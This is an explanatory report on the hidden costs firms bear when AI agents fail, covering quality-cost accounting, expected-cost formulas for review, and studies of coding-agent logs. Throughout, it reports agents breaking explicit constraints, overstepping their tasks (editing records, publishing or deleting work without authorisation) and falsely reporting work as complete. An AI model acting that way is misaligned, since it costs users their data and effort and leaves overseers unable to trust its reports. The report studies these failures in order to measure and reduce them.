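# The hidden operating costs of unreliable AI agents, and how firms account for them

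## What costs does an unreliable agent create, and why are some of them hidden?

An AI agent is a system that uses software tools to carry out tasks, for example by editing files, running commands, updating databases or sending messages. Businesses use agents to write software, answer customers and keep records. When an agent makes a mistake, people have to find and fix it. Their time is part of the agent's cost, but it does not appear on the bill for the agent.

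The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes agents as general-purpose AI models that developers connect to tools such as memory, a web browser and a computer interface. The user sets a goal in ordinary language, and the agent plans and acts toward it with much less human oversight than earlier systems needed. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, Casper and Mindermann (2026) say that agents differ from earlier generative AI because they can act directly on other systems. When a chatbot gets an address wrong, a person decides whether to use it, but an agent with access to the customer database can save the wrong address there itself.

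The developer is the company that trains the model behind the agent, and the deployer is the firm that uses the agent in its own operations. Most of the work of correcting the agent's mistakes happens at the deployer.

### Failure and misbehavior

Sometimes an agent attempts the assigned task and does it badly, which is an honest failure. It misbehaves when it instead acts against its instructions, goes beyond its task, or misreports what it did.

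Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 sessions of programmers working with coding agents and sorted the breakdowns that programmers objected to into seven main forms. Four are honest failures in the sense used here: the agent misreads the project, misreads the request, writes faulty code or botches a command. The other three are misbehavior: the agent breaks an explicit constraint, does more than the programmer asked, or gives a false report of its own work. One episode can involve several forms, as when an agent breaks a rule and then reports having followed it.

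An agent can misbehave in this sense without having aims of its own. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, lists four reasons an agent might take a harmful action: overeagerness, an honest mistake, instructions an attacker has planted in material the agent reads, and a model pursuing its own goal. The company said it did not see the last of these in practice. Its examples of overeagerness include an agent that went too far when a user asked it to "clean up old branches", meaning side copies of a software project. In September 2026, Anthropic reviewed a set of security-test incidents and judged the models' actions misaligned, even though the models had been working on their assigned exercises throughout.

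An employee who finds a wrong entry spends the same half hour on it whether the agent mistyped it or changed a record it should not have touched, so the distinction makes little difference to the firm at first. It matters more when the firm chooses a remedy, because limiting the agent's access will stop overreach but not typing errors. A false report from the agent makes either kind of error more expensive, because the person who receives the report stops checking.

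### An invented example

Imagine that a sales representative at a dental equipment company asks the company's agent to correct the billing address of Harbor Dental, a practice that has moved. The agent searches the customer database for the name, finds four records, changes the address in all four, and replies that it has corrected the customer's record. Three of the records belong to practices with the same name in other towns, which have not moved. The representative opens the record she meant, sees the right address, and moves on.

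At the end of the month, the billing system sends three invoices to the wrong building. Some weeks later, a clerk in accounts receivable chases the payments, and the first practice says it never got an invoice. The clerk assumes someone made a typing error, corrects the address by hand and resends the invoice. Customer support handles an angry call from the second practice. No one brings in the database administrator until the third complaint. The administrator has to work out which records the agent changed, at whose request, and whether it has done the same thing to other customers. Restoring last month's backup would erase a month of legitimate edits, so the administrator repairs the remaining records one at a time. A manager apologizes to the customers, and an engineer narrows the agent's permissions. The sales representative no longer trusts the agent's replies, so for as long as she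 keeps using it, she spends a few minutes after every request looking for changes she did not ask for.

Repair of this kind depends heavily on what the firm had in place beforehand. In *Remediation*, an essay on cleaning up after agents, Vanlightly (2025) lists the usual means: a log of every operation, versioned data, and backups the agent cannot alter. Some actions cannot be undone, such as sending an email that the wrong person has already read. Vanlightly also doubts that the agent should do the repair, since the misjudgment that caused the damage may spoil that too. In the Harbor Dental case, an agent told to undo its work might well restore only one record, because its own account of the job mentions only one.

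### The four kinds of quality cost

Manufacturers have been sorting costs like these since the 1940s. Sadkowski and Jedynak (2022), in *Quality Management and Accounting in Service Industries*, trace the practice to wartime America, where the share of defective military equipment reached as much as 80 percent, and to a first division of the costs at General Electric in 1946. Joseph Juran, one of the founders of quality management, introduced the term "quality costs" in 1951 and compared them to gold in a mine, meaning the gains that lay waiting in better quality. Armand Feigenbaum, who managed manufacturing and quality control at General Electric, gave the scheme its lasting shape. ASQ's *A. V. Feigenbaum*, a profile by the American Society for Quality, credits him with the first text to divide the costs into prevention, appraisal, internal failure and external failure. (Sadkowski and Jedynak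 put a three-part version by W. Masser, from 1957, ahead of his.)

Prevention costs are the money or time a firm spends to keep failures from happening. Appraisal costs, or checking costs, are the costs of finding out whether the work is right. Internal failure costs come from defects that the firm catches before they reach anyone outside. They consist largely of scrap and rework (correcting or redoing work after someone has found a failure). External failure costs come from defects that reach the customer. With agents, these are the costs of escaped failures, which pass every check and cause damage in live use.

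| Kind of cost | In a factory | In the Harbor Dental example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Training, process design | Testing the agent before launch; narrowing its permissions |
| Checking (appraisal) | Inspection, product tests | The representative's look at the record, and her later searches for stray changes |
| Internal failure | Scrap, rework | Putting the three records right before any invoice goes out, had someone noticed |
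| External failure | Complaints, warranty repairs, recalls | Late payments, the angry call, the administrator's investigation, the apology |

Feigenbaum called prevention and checking the costs of control and regarded them as investment, while he counted failure costs as losses. He argued that firms tend to respond to a rise in defects by hiring more inspectors. Because no inspection catches everything, these firms keep paying for both inspectors and failures, when more prevention would have reduced both costs.

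The scheme fits agents well except for its distinction between internal and external failure. A factory inspects products after making them and before shipping them. An agent that writes directly to a live database leaves no time for inspection unless the firm adds a step, such as having a person approve each change before it is made. Without such a step, whether a mistake becomes an internal or an external failure depends on how soon someone happens to notice it.

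### Why the costs stay hidden

A hidden cost here is a cost of using an agent that no budget line or report attributes to the agent. The money is in the books. The dental supplier's payroll includes the clerk's wages, but no record connects her lost morning with the agent. Sadkowski and Jedynak give a slightly wider definition from the quality literature, which also includes the cost of errors that nobody discovers. They cite estimates from 2001 and 2002 that hidden quality costs were more than three times the visible ones. Those estimates predate AI agents by two decades, and there is no good reason to assume the ratio applies to them.

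*Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026), a synthesis of other people's measurements in software engineering, describes the same split for agents. The bill for the model is easy to see, but the rest of the cost is spread across repeated attempts, testing, security scans, reviewers' attention, rework and incidents. Bhati adds that companies often budget for AI licenses before they budget for the capacity to verify what the AI produces. Four things hide these scattered costs.

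The most obvious reason is that the time is salaried and nobody logs it by cause. The clerk earns the same on the day she chases Harbor Dental's invoices as on any other day, and if she fills in a timesheet, it has a code for accounts receivable but none for the agent's errors. The firm loses the other work she would have done. The damage is also usually too small to trigger an incident report. Of the 16,118 episodes that Tang and colleagues identified, 90.5 percent took effort and reduced the programmer's trust but did not harm the system. Even their session logs miss some of the work, because the study counts a failure only when the programmer objects to it in the conversation, which excludes errors that someone fixes by hand without comment. Firms kept poor records of such costs long before AI. T.M. Kubiak, a quality consultant, told Quality Magazine that organizations tend to measure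 scrap and sometimes rework, but little else. *A review of research on cost of quality models and best practices* (Schiffauerova and Thomson, 2006) found that most quality programs did not use quality costing, although the companies that did had lowered their costs. Surveys of working time are meant to fill the gap with staff estimates of the hours.

The agent saved the sales representative perhaps ten minutes, while the clerk, the support desk and the administrator lost hours. If the sales department evaluates the agent, it will see the ten minutes. Economists use the word externality for a cost that falls on someone other than the party whose decision caused it. Here most of the externality stays inside one firm, though the dental practices spend time on the phone too. Redman (2016), writing in Harvard Business Review before agents existed in their present form, called this kind of work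 the "hidden data factory": salespeople struggle with bad data about prospects, and service staff correct flawed orders that came from sales. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Seizing Opportunity in Data Quality* points out that the corrections go on while the problem behind the bad data never goes away. The clerk who fixed the first address herself did her job well, but she also removed evidence that might have helped someone trace the error to the agent. Work also shifts to others in software teams, when a programmer has an agent produce a pull request, which is a proposed change to the software, and a colleague must review it before it can be merged.

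Delay also hides costs. Weeks passed between the agent's edit and the first missing payment, and until then any tally of completed tasks would have counted the job as a success. A false report lengthens the delay. Vanlightly recounts a case in which an agent's command to create a folder failed, but the agent carried on and moved the user's files one by one to the nonexistent folder, which destroyed them. It then reported that stage of the job complete. That user was watching and saw at once that the files were gone, but nobody watches every row of a customer database. By the time the damage surfaces, its cause may be hard to trace. Casper and Mindermann warn that agents' actions may go unrecorded, or that no one may be able to tell which agent acted and on whose authority.

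Even with a good trail, people may disagree about the cause. The representative's request gave a name but no account number, the IT department had given the agent write access to every customer, and years ago somebody had entered four practices under one name with nothing to tell them apart. Any of these could be recorded as the cause, and each points to a different department. People also overwrite the wrong record now and then, so some of the clerk's chasing would have happened without any agent. In the study by Tang and colleagues, the cause could not be determined from the conversation in about 27 percent of episodes, and the share was close to half for faulty code and false reports. When two of the researchers independently labeled the same 100 episodes using a shared codebook, they agreed on the form of the failure 79 percent of the time but on its cause only 65 percent. Departments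 in a firm also have their own interests to defend, so a cost that several of them might have caused can easily be charged to none of them.

### Three kinds of safety investment

Safety investment is spending to reduce harmful agent behavior. A firm can contain the agent, monitor it, or get a model that behaves better, and it may pay for one of these and neglect the others.

Containment limits what the agent can do. The dental supplier could let its agent write to only one record per request, or require a person's approval for anything more. Casper and Mindermann describe the general rule, least privilege, under which an agent has only the access its current task needs. In their division of the work, developers build permission checks into the agent, deployers decide which actions need fresh approval, and cloud platforms supply isolated environments for the agent to run in. Containment works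 without a diagnosis. Anthropic observes that the defense is to block the action, whichever of its four categories the cause falls into. Containment cannot help when the agent makes a mistake within its permissions, such as entering a wrong house number in the one record it may edit.

Monitoring means keeping logs that the agent cannot tamper with, comparing its actions with the request, and raising an alarm when the two diverge. An alert that a request about one customer had changed four records would have reduced the Harbor Dental affair to a few minutes of rework. Feigenbaum would class monitoring as a checking cost, and it is an ongoing one because someone has to read the alerts. Monitoring also makes hidden costs easier to see, since the logs link a later repair to the action that made it necessary.

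The remaining option is to train the model to keep to its task and report accurately. Like containment, this is prevention, but usually only the developer can do it. A deployer can complain, switch to another developer's model, or pay more for one with a better record, but it does not usually retrain the model itself. The supplier that restricts its agent to one record at a time has therefore solved the problem only for itself, and the same model will go on changing four records at any other firm that gives it the access.

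## How is the full cost of an agent's work calculated?

A firm needs to know what an agent's failures already cost before deciding how much to spend on containing or monitoring the agent. One way to find out is to calculate the average cost of a task, including review, repairs and damage as well as the model bill.

### The cost of one task

Two costs arise on every task: the running cost of the agent, c, and the cost of having someone review the result, r. The other costs arise only when the agent fails. If it succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. The reviewer catches a share d of the failures, and each of those costs R in rework. The rest escape, and each escaped failure costs the firm L on average. The expected cost of a task is then:

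E = c + r + (1 − p)[dR + (1 − d)L]

If nobody reviews the work, r disappears and every failure escapes, which leaves:

E = c + (1 − p)L

Suppose the dental equipment company also has its agent write price quotes. All the figures are illustrative. Running the agent costs $2 per quote, and a reviewer spends 15 minutes on each one, which costs $15. The agent gets 80 percent of the quotes right. The reviewer catches three-quarters of the bad ones, and correcting a bad quote takes an hour and costs $60. A bad quote that reaches a customer costs $1,000 on average, because the company either honors a price that is too low or loses the order.

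| Cost of 100 quotes | With review | Without review |
|---|---|---|
| Running the agent | $200 | $200 |
| Review | $1,500 | $0 |
| Rework | $900 (15 quotes) | $0 |
| Escaped failures | $5,000 (5 quotes) | $20,000 (20 quotes) |
| Total | $7,600 | $20,200 |
| **Average per quote** | **$76** | **$202** |

The developer's invoice covers only the $2. Whether $76 is a good price depends on what a quote costs when an employee writes it, including the cost of the employee's mistakes.

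Prevention changes the terms in the formula but has no term of its own. A company that stops its agent from offering large discounts lowers L, and one that switches to a better model raises p. If p rose from 80 to 90 percent, the reviewed quote would cost $46.50 instead of $76. A company that writes 1,000 quotes a year could therefore spend up to $29,500 a year on that improvement and still break even.

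### When review stops paying

The firm pays for review on every task. In return, a share d of the failures cost R to repair instead of doing damage worth L. Review is worth its price as long as:

r < (1 − p) × d × (L − R)

In the example, d × (L − R) is $705, so reviewing every quote at $15 each saves money only if the agent fails more than about 2.1 percent of the time.

The cutoff rises with the cost of a mistake. If a bad quote cost $10,000, review would be worth paying for until the agent was right 99.8 percent of the time. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a rule of the same form for single fields that an AI system reads from a document. Using one confidence cutoff for all fields is therefore generally wrong, since a mistake in an account number may cost far more than one in a fax number.

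A firm can rarely be sure whether its agent's failure rate is above or below the cutoff. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses a standard statistical rule to calculate how many tasks a firm must check, without finding a failure, to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below the cutoff. For the quotes, the firm would need to check about 140 in a row without finding a bad one. This number assumes the checks catch every failure, but the company's reviewer misses one bad quote in four. The result also applies only to the kind of task the firm has checked.

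### A loss the firm has not seen yet

L is the hardest number to estimate. If the sales manager has seen only a few bad quotes, each of which ended with a phone call and a small credit, the manager might put L at $50. The formula then gives a cost of $28.50 with review and $12 without, so the manager drops the review. The manager would turn down even a free review, because correcting a bad quote costs $60 and letting it go appears to cost only $50.

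If the agent is right 80 percent of the time, review saves money whenever L, the average loss from a wrong quote, is above $160. If the true average is still $1,000, the company is now paying $202 per quote but believes it is paying $12.

A careful manager could make the same mistake, because an average can depend on rare events. Suppose 99 out of 100 escaped failures cost $50 each and the other costs about $95,000, so the average is again about $1,000. Without review, about 20 bad quotes in the first 100 will reach customers, and there is an 82 percent chance that none of them is the expensive kind. In that case, the manager's experience with those 100 quotes would suggest that review was a waste of money. The estimate may also be low because part of the loss falls on other departments.

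### Filling in the terms

*GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on professional work, includes a calculation that adds the time to run the model, the time to review its work, and the time to redo the work whenever the model's version is not better than an expert's. Across 220 tasks, experts took an average of 404 minutes to do the work and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. GPT-5 produced its attempts 90 times faster than the experts, who preferred its version 39 percent of the time. With review and redoing included, GPT-5 made the work only 1.12 times faster and 1.18 times cheaper.

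GPT-5 is an old model by now, and a better model's work would need less redoing. But Lijo points out that even a perfect model that answered instantly could make this process at most 3.7 times faster, because the review alone takes 109 of the original 404 minutes.

The calculation omits L, and OpenAI's researchers acknowledge that it leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. Experts rated roughly 3 percent of GPT-5's losing attempts, or a little under 2 percent of all its attempts, as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, like a false diagnosis. If reviewers missed a quarter of these, as in the quote example, an average loss of about $12,000 on each missed attempt would cancel the saving of about $55 per task.

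Measurements of d, the share of failures a check catches, are harder to find. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) reports a figure for an automated spreadsheet check that the company Leni built into its own product. After the agent edits a workbook, a separate program recalculates it, and a small AI model compares the results with the task. Over 400 tasks, the check caught about 20 percent of the failures, and the agent fixed about three-quarters of those, rescuing six tasks. In preliminary runs where the model that had edited the workbook also did the comparing, the number rescued was only two. These are small counts from a vendor testing its own system, but they suggest that a d of 75 percent may be too high for some kinds of check. With d at 20 percent, a reviewed quote would cost $179.40.

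Dastidar also models a cost missing from the formula above. A checker sometimes flags correct work, and the "correction" may then spoil it. If checking spoils more tasks than it fixes, it makes the results worse. Leni found no such damage in its spreadsheet test.

### How much checking is enough, and for whom?

A reviewer who spends longer on a quote will catch more mistakes, but will find fewer in each extra minute than in the one before. Lijo models review as a search with these diminishing returns and calculates the review length that minimizes the total expected time spent on review, repairs and missed errors. In his example, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and missing it adds 600 minutes of work later. The best review lasts about 12 minutes if the AI is wrong 10 percent of the time, and less than one minute if it is wrong 1 percent of the time.

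Errors get through in about 0.85 percent of tasks in both cases. The better model saves the reviewer time, but the customer receives no better work until the model's error rate drops below 0.85 percent, at which point checking is no longer worthwhile. The exact result depends on how the chance of finding an error grows with checking time, and it does not hold for every pattern Lijo tried.

In the same model, a reviewer who thinks the AI is ten times more reliable than it is appears about 12 minutes faster per task, but loses the firm 33.5 minutes once the extra errors come back. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked short financial briefs. Lijo had planted a wrong figure in 30 percent of them. When the prompt gave the true error rate, no wrong figure got through. When the prompt put the rate at 3 percent, the reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and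 22.5 percent of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Based on the times given in the prompt, this saved 21 minutes of checking per brief and caused 135 minutes of later work. The test covered only one AI model, which was told these times explicitly, so it is weak evidence about human reviewers.

People may also check too little even when they know the error rate. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models an employee who decides whether to hand a task to an AI system and how much effort to put into checking the result. The employee gains if the task succeeds, loses if it fails, and bears the effort. The employer usually has a larger stake in the outcome. The employee's best choice is to do the work by hand, delegate it and check, or delegate it without checking. A small change in the employee's skill or the AI's quality can change which of these is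 best.

The paper's illustrative settings show how this can hurt the employer. Success is worth 14 units more than failure to the employee and 26 units more to the employer, who bears only 30 percent of the cost of the employee's effort. Suppose an employee is bad at spotting AI errors and succeeds 75 percent of the time by hand, which takes 2 units of effort. If the AI succeeds 60 percent of the time, delegating saves those 2 units but loses 2.1 in expected success, so the employee keeps working by hand. If the AI improves to 65 percent, the loss falls to 1.4, and the employee delegates everything without checking. The employer then loses 2.6 units in expected success and gains only 0.6 from the saved effort, so the better AI leaves it 2 units worse off.

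In the quote example, a sales representative who would personally bear only $50 of a $1,000 loss makes the same calculation as the mistaken manager. She will also skip the review, even though her estimates are correct. Huang and colleagues find that when employers can observe checking, paying employees for it leads more of them to check.

All of this is theory so far, though the researchers fit the model to records of one clinician reading 38 X-ray cases. The clinician matched the experts on 44.7 percent of the cases when working alone. With the AI's help, the clinician matched them on 39.5 percent and took about a third less time. The researchers present this as an example of how to fill in the model and say it does not validate the model's causal claims.

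### Choosing which tasks to review

A firm can also review only the results most likely to be wrong, if it can identify them. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, measured how much review this saves on six kinds of document work from financial services, using four AI models. The aim was to keep errors below 1 percent of the output. When the models gave only their answers, a person had to review everything. When they also had to cite their sources and state their confidence, a person had to review 49 percent of the output, and errors stayed within the limit in 17 of 20 setups. Having the models recheck their own answers reduced the share to 44 percent but took 2.3 times as long as giving answers alone. Errors then stayed within the limit in 16 of 20 setups, though the difference between 16 and 17 means little with so few setups.

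*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a qualification test for agents, called READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment). Most of the test's developers work at the AI company Scale AI. A firm using the test first sets a target for how often the agent and its reviewers together must get the right result. It then looks for the cheapest rule that meets the target, such as sending every case to a person when the agent's stated confidence is below some cutoff. Finally, it tries the rule on cases not used to choose it. The agent qualifies only if the result exceeds the target by a margin that allows for statistical error.

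The researchers tried READY on 16 AI systems and 750 audits of patient records. One question was whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8 percent of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5 percent. To qualify at a target of 76 percent, GPT-5.4 needed a person to review 39.2 percent of its cases, while Sonnet 5 needed review on 29.6 percent. Sonnet 5 needed less review because its stated confidence better predicted its mistakes. GLM-5.2 seemed to need review on 10.9 percent of cases, but its result was too close to the target to qualify.

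The test used real answers from the agents, but the researchers assumed that a human reviewer would resolve 90 percent of cases correctly. GPT-5.4 would fail to qualify if the true figure were below about 80 percent. Comparisons at a single target are also rough, because many systems state their confidence in only a few round numbers, so the firm may have to pick a cutoff that sends far more cases to review than necessary. A target of 76 percent also allows almost a quarter of the audits to be wrong. READY lets a firm add a limit on severe losses, but the test counted every mistake equally, so its results don't measure L.

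### Estimating oversight before launch

Many agents work in a long series of steps, so small error rates compound. An agent that gets each step right 95 percent of the time will complete ten steps without an error only about 60 percent of the time. A firm can require a person to approve some of the steps, but it would like to know beforehand how many approvals it will need.

Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, estimate the full cost of an agent's work from a firm's existing records of how its employees do that work. They use a Markov model, in which the chances of each next step depend only on the current situation. They count how often each situation comes up in the records and what happened next. They mark a situation for human approval if it is rare, if the next step has varied a great deal, or if a lot of money is at stake. The expected cost of a case is the cost of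 running all its steps automatically, plus the expected number of approvals times the extra cost of a human decision. They also add a penalty for each wrong step that nobody reviewed.

The study tested the method on records of 251,734 purchases at a multinational company. It used the oldest 80 percent of cases to build a simulated agent that always took the most common next step, and the newest 20 percent to test it. Under one set of approval rules, each case needed 2.26 approvals on average, and 49.6 percent of cases went through without an unreviewed error. Stricter rules raised these figures to 3.02 approvals and 55.6 percent. The study doesn't give the cost of an approval. At $15 each, as in the quote example, the stricter rules would cost $11.40 more per case and prevent six failures in every 100 cases, so they would save money if a failed case cost more than $190.

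The data are real, but the agent is much simpler than an AI model. The test counts any departure from what the employee did as an error, even if the agent's choice would have worked, and it counts every human decision as correct. A firm could use the method to compare approval rules before launch, but it would still need to measure its own agent's error rate.

### Production-qualified changes and the verification tax

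Bhati proposes two measures for firms that use agents to write software. A production-qualified change is one that has passed every check the firm requires for that type of change. A documentation fix might need one quick look, while a change to the payment system might need several tests and a security review. A firm that counted only qualified changes would give an agent no credit for code that reviewers reject. It would still count a change that led to an escaped failure, unless the firm also required a trouble-free period in live use.

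The verification tax is the cost of automated tests, review, security checks and rework, divided by the initial cost of producing the work. For the reviewed quotes, the company spends $15 on review and an average of $9 on rework for every $2 it spends on the agent, so the tax is 12. If it drops the review, the tax falls to zero, but the cost of a quote rises from $76 to $202. Bhati therefore warns against minimizing the ratio and suggests lowering it only while holding reliability constant. The tax excludes the damage from escaped failures, which is counted in the total cost to deliver, so a firm would have to track both. Bhati describes these measures as proposals that still need validation, and has not yet tried them on any firm's data.

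## What goes wrong in everyday use, and who puts it right?

To estimate an agent's full cost, a firm needs to know how often the agent fails and how much work each failure takes to fix. The best public evidence comes from logs of programmers working with coding agents, which record what the programmer asked for, what the agent did and, often, what the programmer said when the result was wrong.

### Finding failures in the logs

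Tang and colleagues drew their 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects whose programmers had published their conversations with agents along with their code. The sessions date from September 2024 to April 2026. An AI model, GPT-5.4, read each session as a whole, because a complaint late in a conversation may refer to a much earlier instruction. It listed each breakdown the programmer had objected to, with quotations as evidence.

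This first pass produced 29,896 possible episodes. A second pass by the same model removed almost half of them. The first pass had flagged some of these even though the programmer never complained, and others for skipped work that the agent might have done outside the logged conversation. Two experts then checked 200 of the remaining 16,118 episodes and judged 93 percent of that sample genuine. They also rated how completely the method had covered 30 sessions, with an average score of 1.77 out of 2. The count, about four episodes for every five sessions, is therefore a fairly good guide to what these programmers complained about.

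| What the agent did | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38.3% | Turned a minimal database change into a full migration |
| Misread the request | 27.0% | Added endless scrolling when the programmer wanted numbered pages |
| Gave a false report of its work | 22.6% | Declared a feature complete that failed on first use |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | Added a test that expected the wrong answer |
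| Misread the project | 11.6% | Blamed old settings for errors in the current code |
| Did more than the programmer asked | 10.2% | Changed a slide's shape when asked why it looked that way |
| Botched a command | 2.9% | Used syntax that the programmer's system did not accept |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because an episode can take more than one form. The programmers were partly responsible too, because they had left something important out of 44 percent of the misread requests.

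Most false reports are premature claims of success. One programmer asked an agent to confirm, item by item, that a task was finished. The agent replied that all ten parts were in place, but the programmer then got an error because the database lacked a column the new feature needed. In 28 percent of the false reports, the agent had also broken one of the programmer's constraints.

### Mostly effort, rarely damage

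In 90.5 percent of episodes, the only harm was lost effort and trust. Another 8.4 percent caused damage that was easy to reverse, such as a broken build. Only 11 episodes, or 0.07 percent, caused damage that was hard to reverse. In most of these, the agent had acted without authorization, such as by publishing a release without confirmation or deleting unsaved work.

Wasted effort is hard to distinguish from minor damage. On a sample of 100 episodes, the AI model's severity ratings matched the experts' final ratings 64 percent of the time, and the two experts had initially agreed with each other on 71 percent. When the researchers repeated the analysis on 500 sessions with another model, Claude Opus 4.8, the two models differed mainly over this distinction. The share of episodes with damage that was hard to reverse stayed below 2 percent.

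Low damage doesn't mean that the agents were safe to leave alone, because programmers were watching and many of them stopped a mistake before it could spread. Software projects also keep old versions of their files, which makes many mistakes easy to undo. When agents did cause damage, how far it spread varied with how people were using them. Some agents work inside a code editor, where the programmer follows each change closely. Others run from a command line, where programmers tend to hand over larger tasks. Damage reached the wider project or outside systems in 39 percent of the damaging episodes on the command line, compared with 14 percent in editors.

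### Who makes the correction?

Only 1,504 episodes, or 9.3 percent, had a resolution visible in the conversation. In 91.5 percent of those, the agent fixed the problem after the programmer pushed back. The programmer took over the work in 5.5 percent, and the agent corrected itself in 3 percent.

Agents fix their own mistakes more often than the 91.5 percent figure suggests, because the study leaves out errors that an agent noticed and repaired before anyone complained. The conversations don't show how the other 90.7 percent of episodes ended. Programmers often report a problem and then say nothing when it goes away.

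Agents did better when the computer gave them immediate feedback. Among botched commands with a visible resolution, the agent corrected about a fifth without help, probably because a bad command usually produces an error message. There is no such message when an agent ignores an instruction or misunderstands what someone wants, so a person who knows what the result should be has to correct it. That person doesn't have to be a programmer. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions with its own coding agent, found that people in other major occupations succeeded at coding tasks nearly as often as software engineers. Sessions succeeded more often when the person knew more about the subject.

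Corrections also may not last. After a session with at least one episode, the next session on the same project had another 52 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent after a session without any episodes. The gap may exist because some projects are harder or have more demanding programmers, but Tang and colleagues also found that the same form of failure tended to come back.

### Fewer failures, but a different mix

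Between February 2025 and April 2026, episodes per prompt fell, likely in part because agents improved. Another likely reason is that more of the later sessions took place on the command line, where there were about 5 episodes per 100 prompts, compared with 13 in editors.

Over the same period, broken constraints and false reports grew as a share of all episodes, while the shares of faulty code, misread projects and overreach fell. Broken constraints gained share in both editors and command-line sessions. False reports did too, but the increase within each setting was small enough that it could be due to chance. Because the total number of episodes fell, these larger shares don't necessarily mean that agents broke more constraints or made more false reports than before.

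Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward working code more than obeying instructions or reporting honestly, because it is easier to measure whether code works. For a deployer, this could mean that checking costs fall more slowly than the failure rate. Tests can catch faulty code automatically, but someone still has to check whether the agent respected constraints and reported its work honestly.

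### How much of the agent's code do programmers keep?

Deleted code, like a complaint, is a sign of wasted work. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) used logs from programmers who had installed a tool that links each session to the code they later committed, meaning saved to the project's permanent history. The researchers replayed the agent's edits line by line to see how much of its code the programmers committed.

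The first release of *SWE-chat*, in April 2026, covered 6,000 sessions, in which only 44 percent of the agents' code survived. By September, the dataset had grown to almost 18,000 sessions and the figure had risen to 59 percent. Agents may have improved, but the sample had also changed. It included more than three times as many projects, and a smaller share of the sessions used Claude Code.

Programmers deleted about 30 percent of what the agents wrote. The agent or the programmer overwrote the rest of the lost code before the commit. Not all of this was a failure, since people also try out ideas and drop them. Survival was high, at 65 percent, in sessions where the agent wrote more than 99 percent of the committed code, which the researchers call vibe coding. The programmers may have gotten better code or looked at it less carefully. An automated scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses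 per 1,000 lines in vibe-coded commits, about four times the rate in commits where people wrote all the code. If some of those weaknesses are real, the programmers saved time on checking but left a possible escaped failure for later.

Baumann and colleagues also found that programmers interrupted the agent or pushed back on about half of all prompts in Claude Code sessions. That is around ten times the command-line rate found by Tang and colleagues, even though the two studies share many sessions. The gap arises mainly because Baumann and colleagues include messages that add missing information or steer the agent in a new direction, while Tang and colleagues count only breakdowns with clear evidence. A single breakdown may also draw several complaints. A firm that treated every follow-up message as rework would greatly overstate its agent's failures, because some of that back-and-forth is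 people working out what they want.

### The failures people report

Public issue trackers, where users report software problems, give a much more alarming picture. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) started with 16,586 reports about 13 AI coding tools and models. Three AI models narrowed these down to 789, and human reviewers confirmed 547 of them as safety failures during ordinary use.

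The researchers rated 326 of the 547 cases, or about 60 percent, as high or critical in severity. Data loss occurred in 170 cases and financial loss in 48. In one case, a programmer asked an agent to set up cloud computing for a small dataset, and the agent chose an enterprise-grade database. The programmer noticed six months later, when a $2,400 bill arrived for a setup that should have cost about $30.

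The two studies are compatible. People rarely write a public report about an agent that misunderstood a request and fixed it a minute later, so issue trackers collect the worst cases. Al Hasan and Biswas point out that their data cannot show how often agents fail. Even so, the most common problem in both studies was that agents broke constraints or instructions, which happened in 40 percent of the reported failures, compared with 38 percent in the session logs. The reports also show that a small mistake can become expensive when nobody notices it, as with the database that cost a few hundred dollars a month.

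### What the logs miss

Besides the errors that programmers fix by hand without comment, the logs miss some failed sessions. If someone gives up on a session and throws away all the agent's work, that session may never enter *SWE-chat*. Baumann and colleagues had an AI model rate each session's success out of 100, and the average was 73. They calculate that the average would have been about 59 if another 20 percent of sessions had been abandoned and scored zero.

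The logs also come from programmers who chose to make them public, and they leave out companies' private projects. They are a tiny sample of actual use. *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, by Liu, Qiu and colleagues, describes a sample of 13 million GitHub Copilot sessions from June 2026 alone, though it covers the demands on computing systems rather than how often agents failed.

Failures that nobody notices are even harder to count. Potts and Sudhof looked for them in 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 (*Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, 2026). An AI model judged that something had gone wrong in 63 percent of the conversations. In 79 percent of those failures, the user gave no clear sign of a problem, and the failure was plainly visible in only 12 percent.

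Most of these conversations contained only one message from the user, so the user had no chance to object within the conversation. In longer conversations, the share of failures without a clear sign fell to 50 percent. The researchers also had four newer models answer 2,000 of the old questions. The newer models failed much less often, and most of their failures still showed no clear sign, but this test used only single-message conversations. The longer conversations are better evidence, and they suggest that complaints could miss about half of all failures.

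Those conversations involved chatbots, which could give a bad answer but could not change a customer's records. No comparable public logs seem to exist for agents in customer service or office work. Programming may be a poor guide to these jobs, because bad code often produces an error and a programmer can usually restore an earlier version. The agent's work on the Harbor Dental request, for example, would look like a success in a log.

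### The price of a typical correction

None of these studies timed the corrections, but Baumann and colleagues reported how long turns took in Claude Code sessions. The median turn, from the user's prompt to the end of the agent's response, took about 20 seconds, and nine out of ten turns took less than a minute and a half. To correct an ordinary mistake, a programmer has to notice it, write a short message, wait for the agent and look at the new result. This probably takes a few minutes, although some corrections need several attempts.

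Suppose a programmer takes three minutes to correct an agent's mistake, and the programmer's time costs $60 an hour. Each correction then costs $3, too little for anyone to file an incident report. A programmer who makes ten corrections a day would spend half an hour on them, which would cost the firm $6,600 over 220 working days, and none of that might appear in its incident records.

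## How much working time do surveys say goes into checking and repair?

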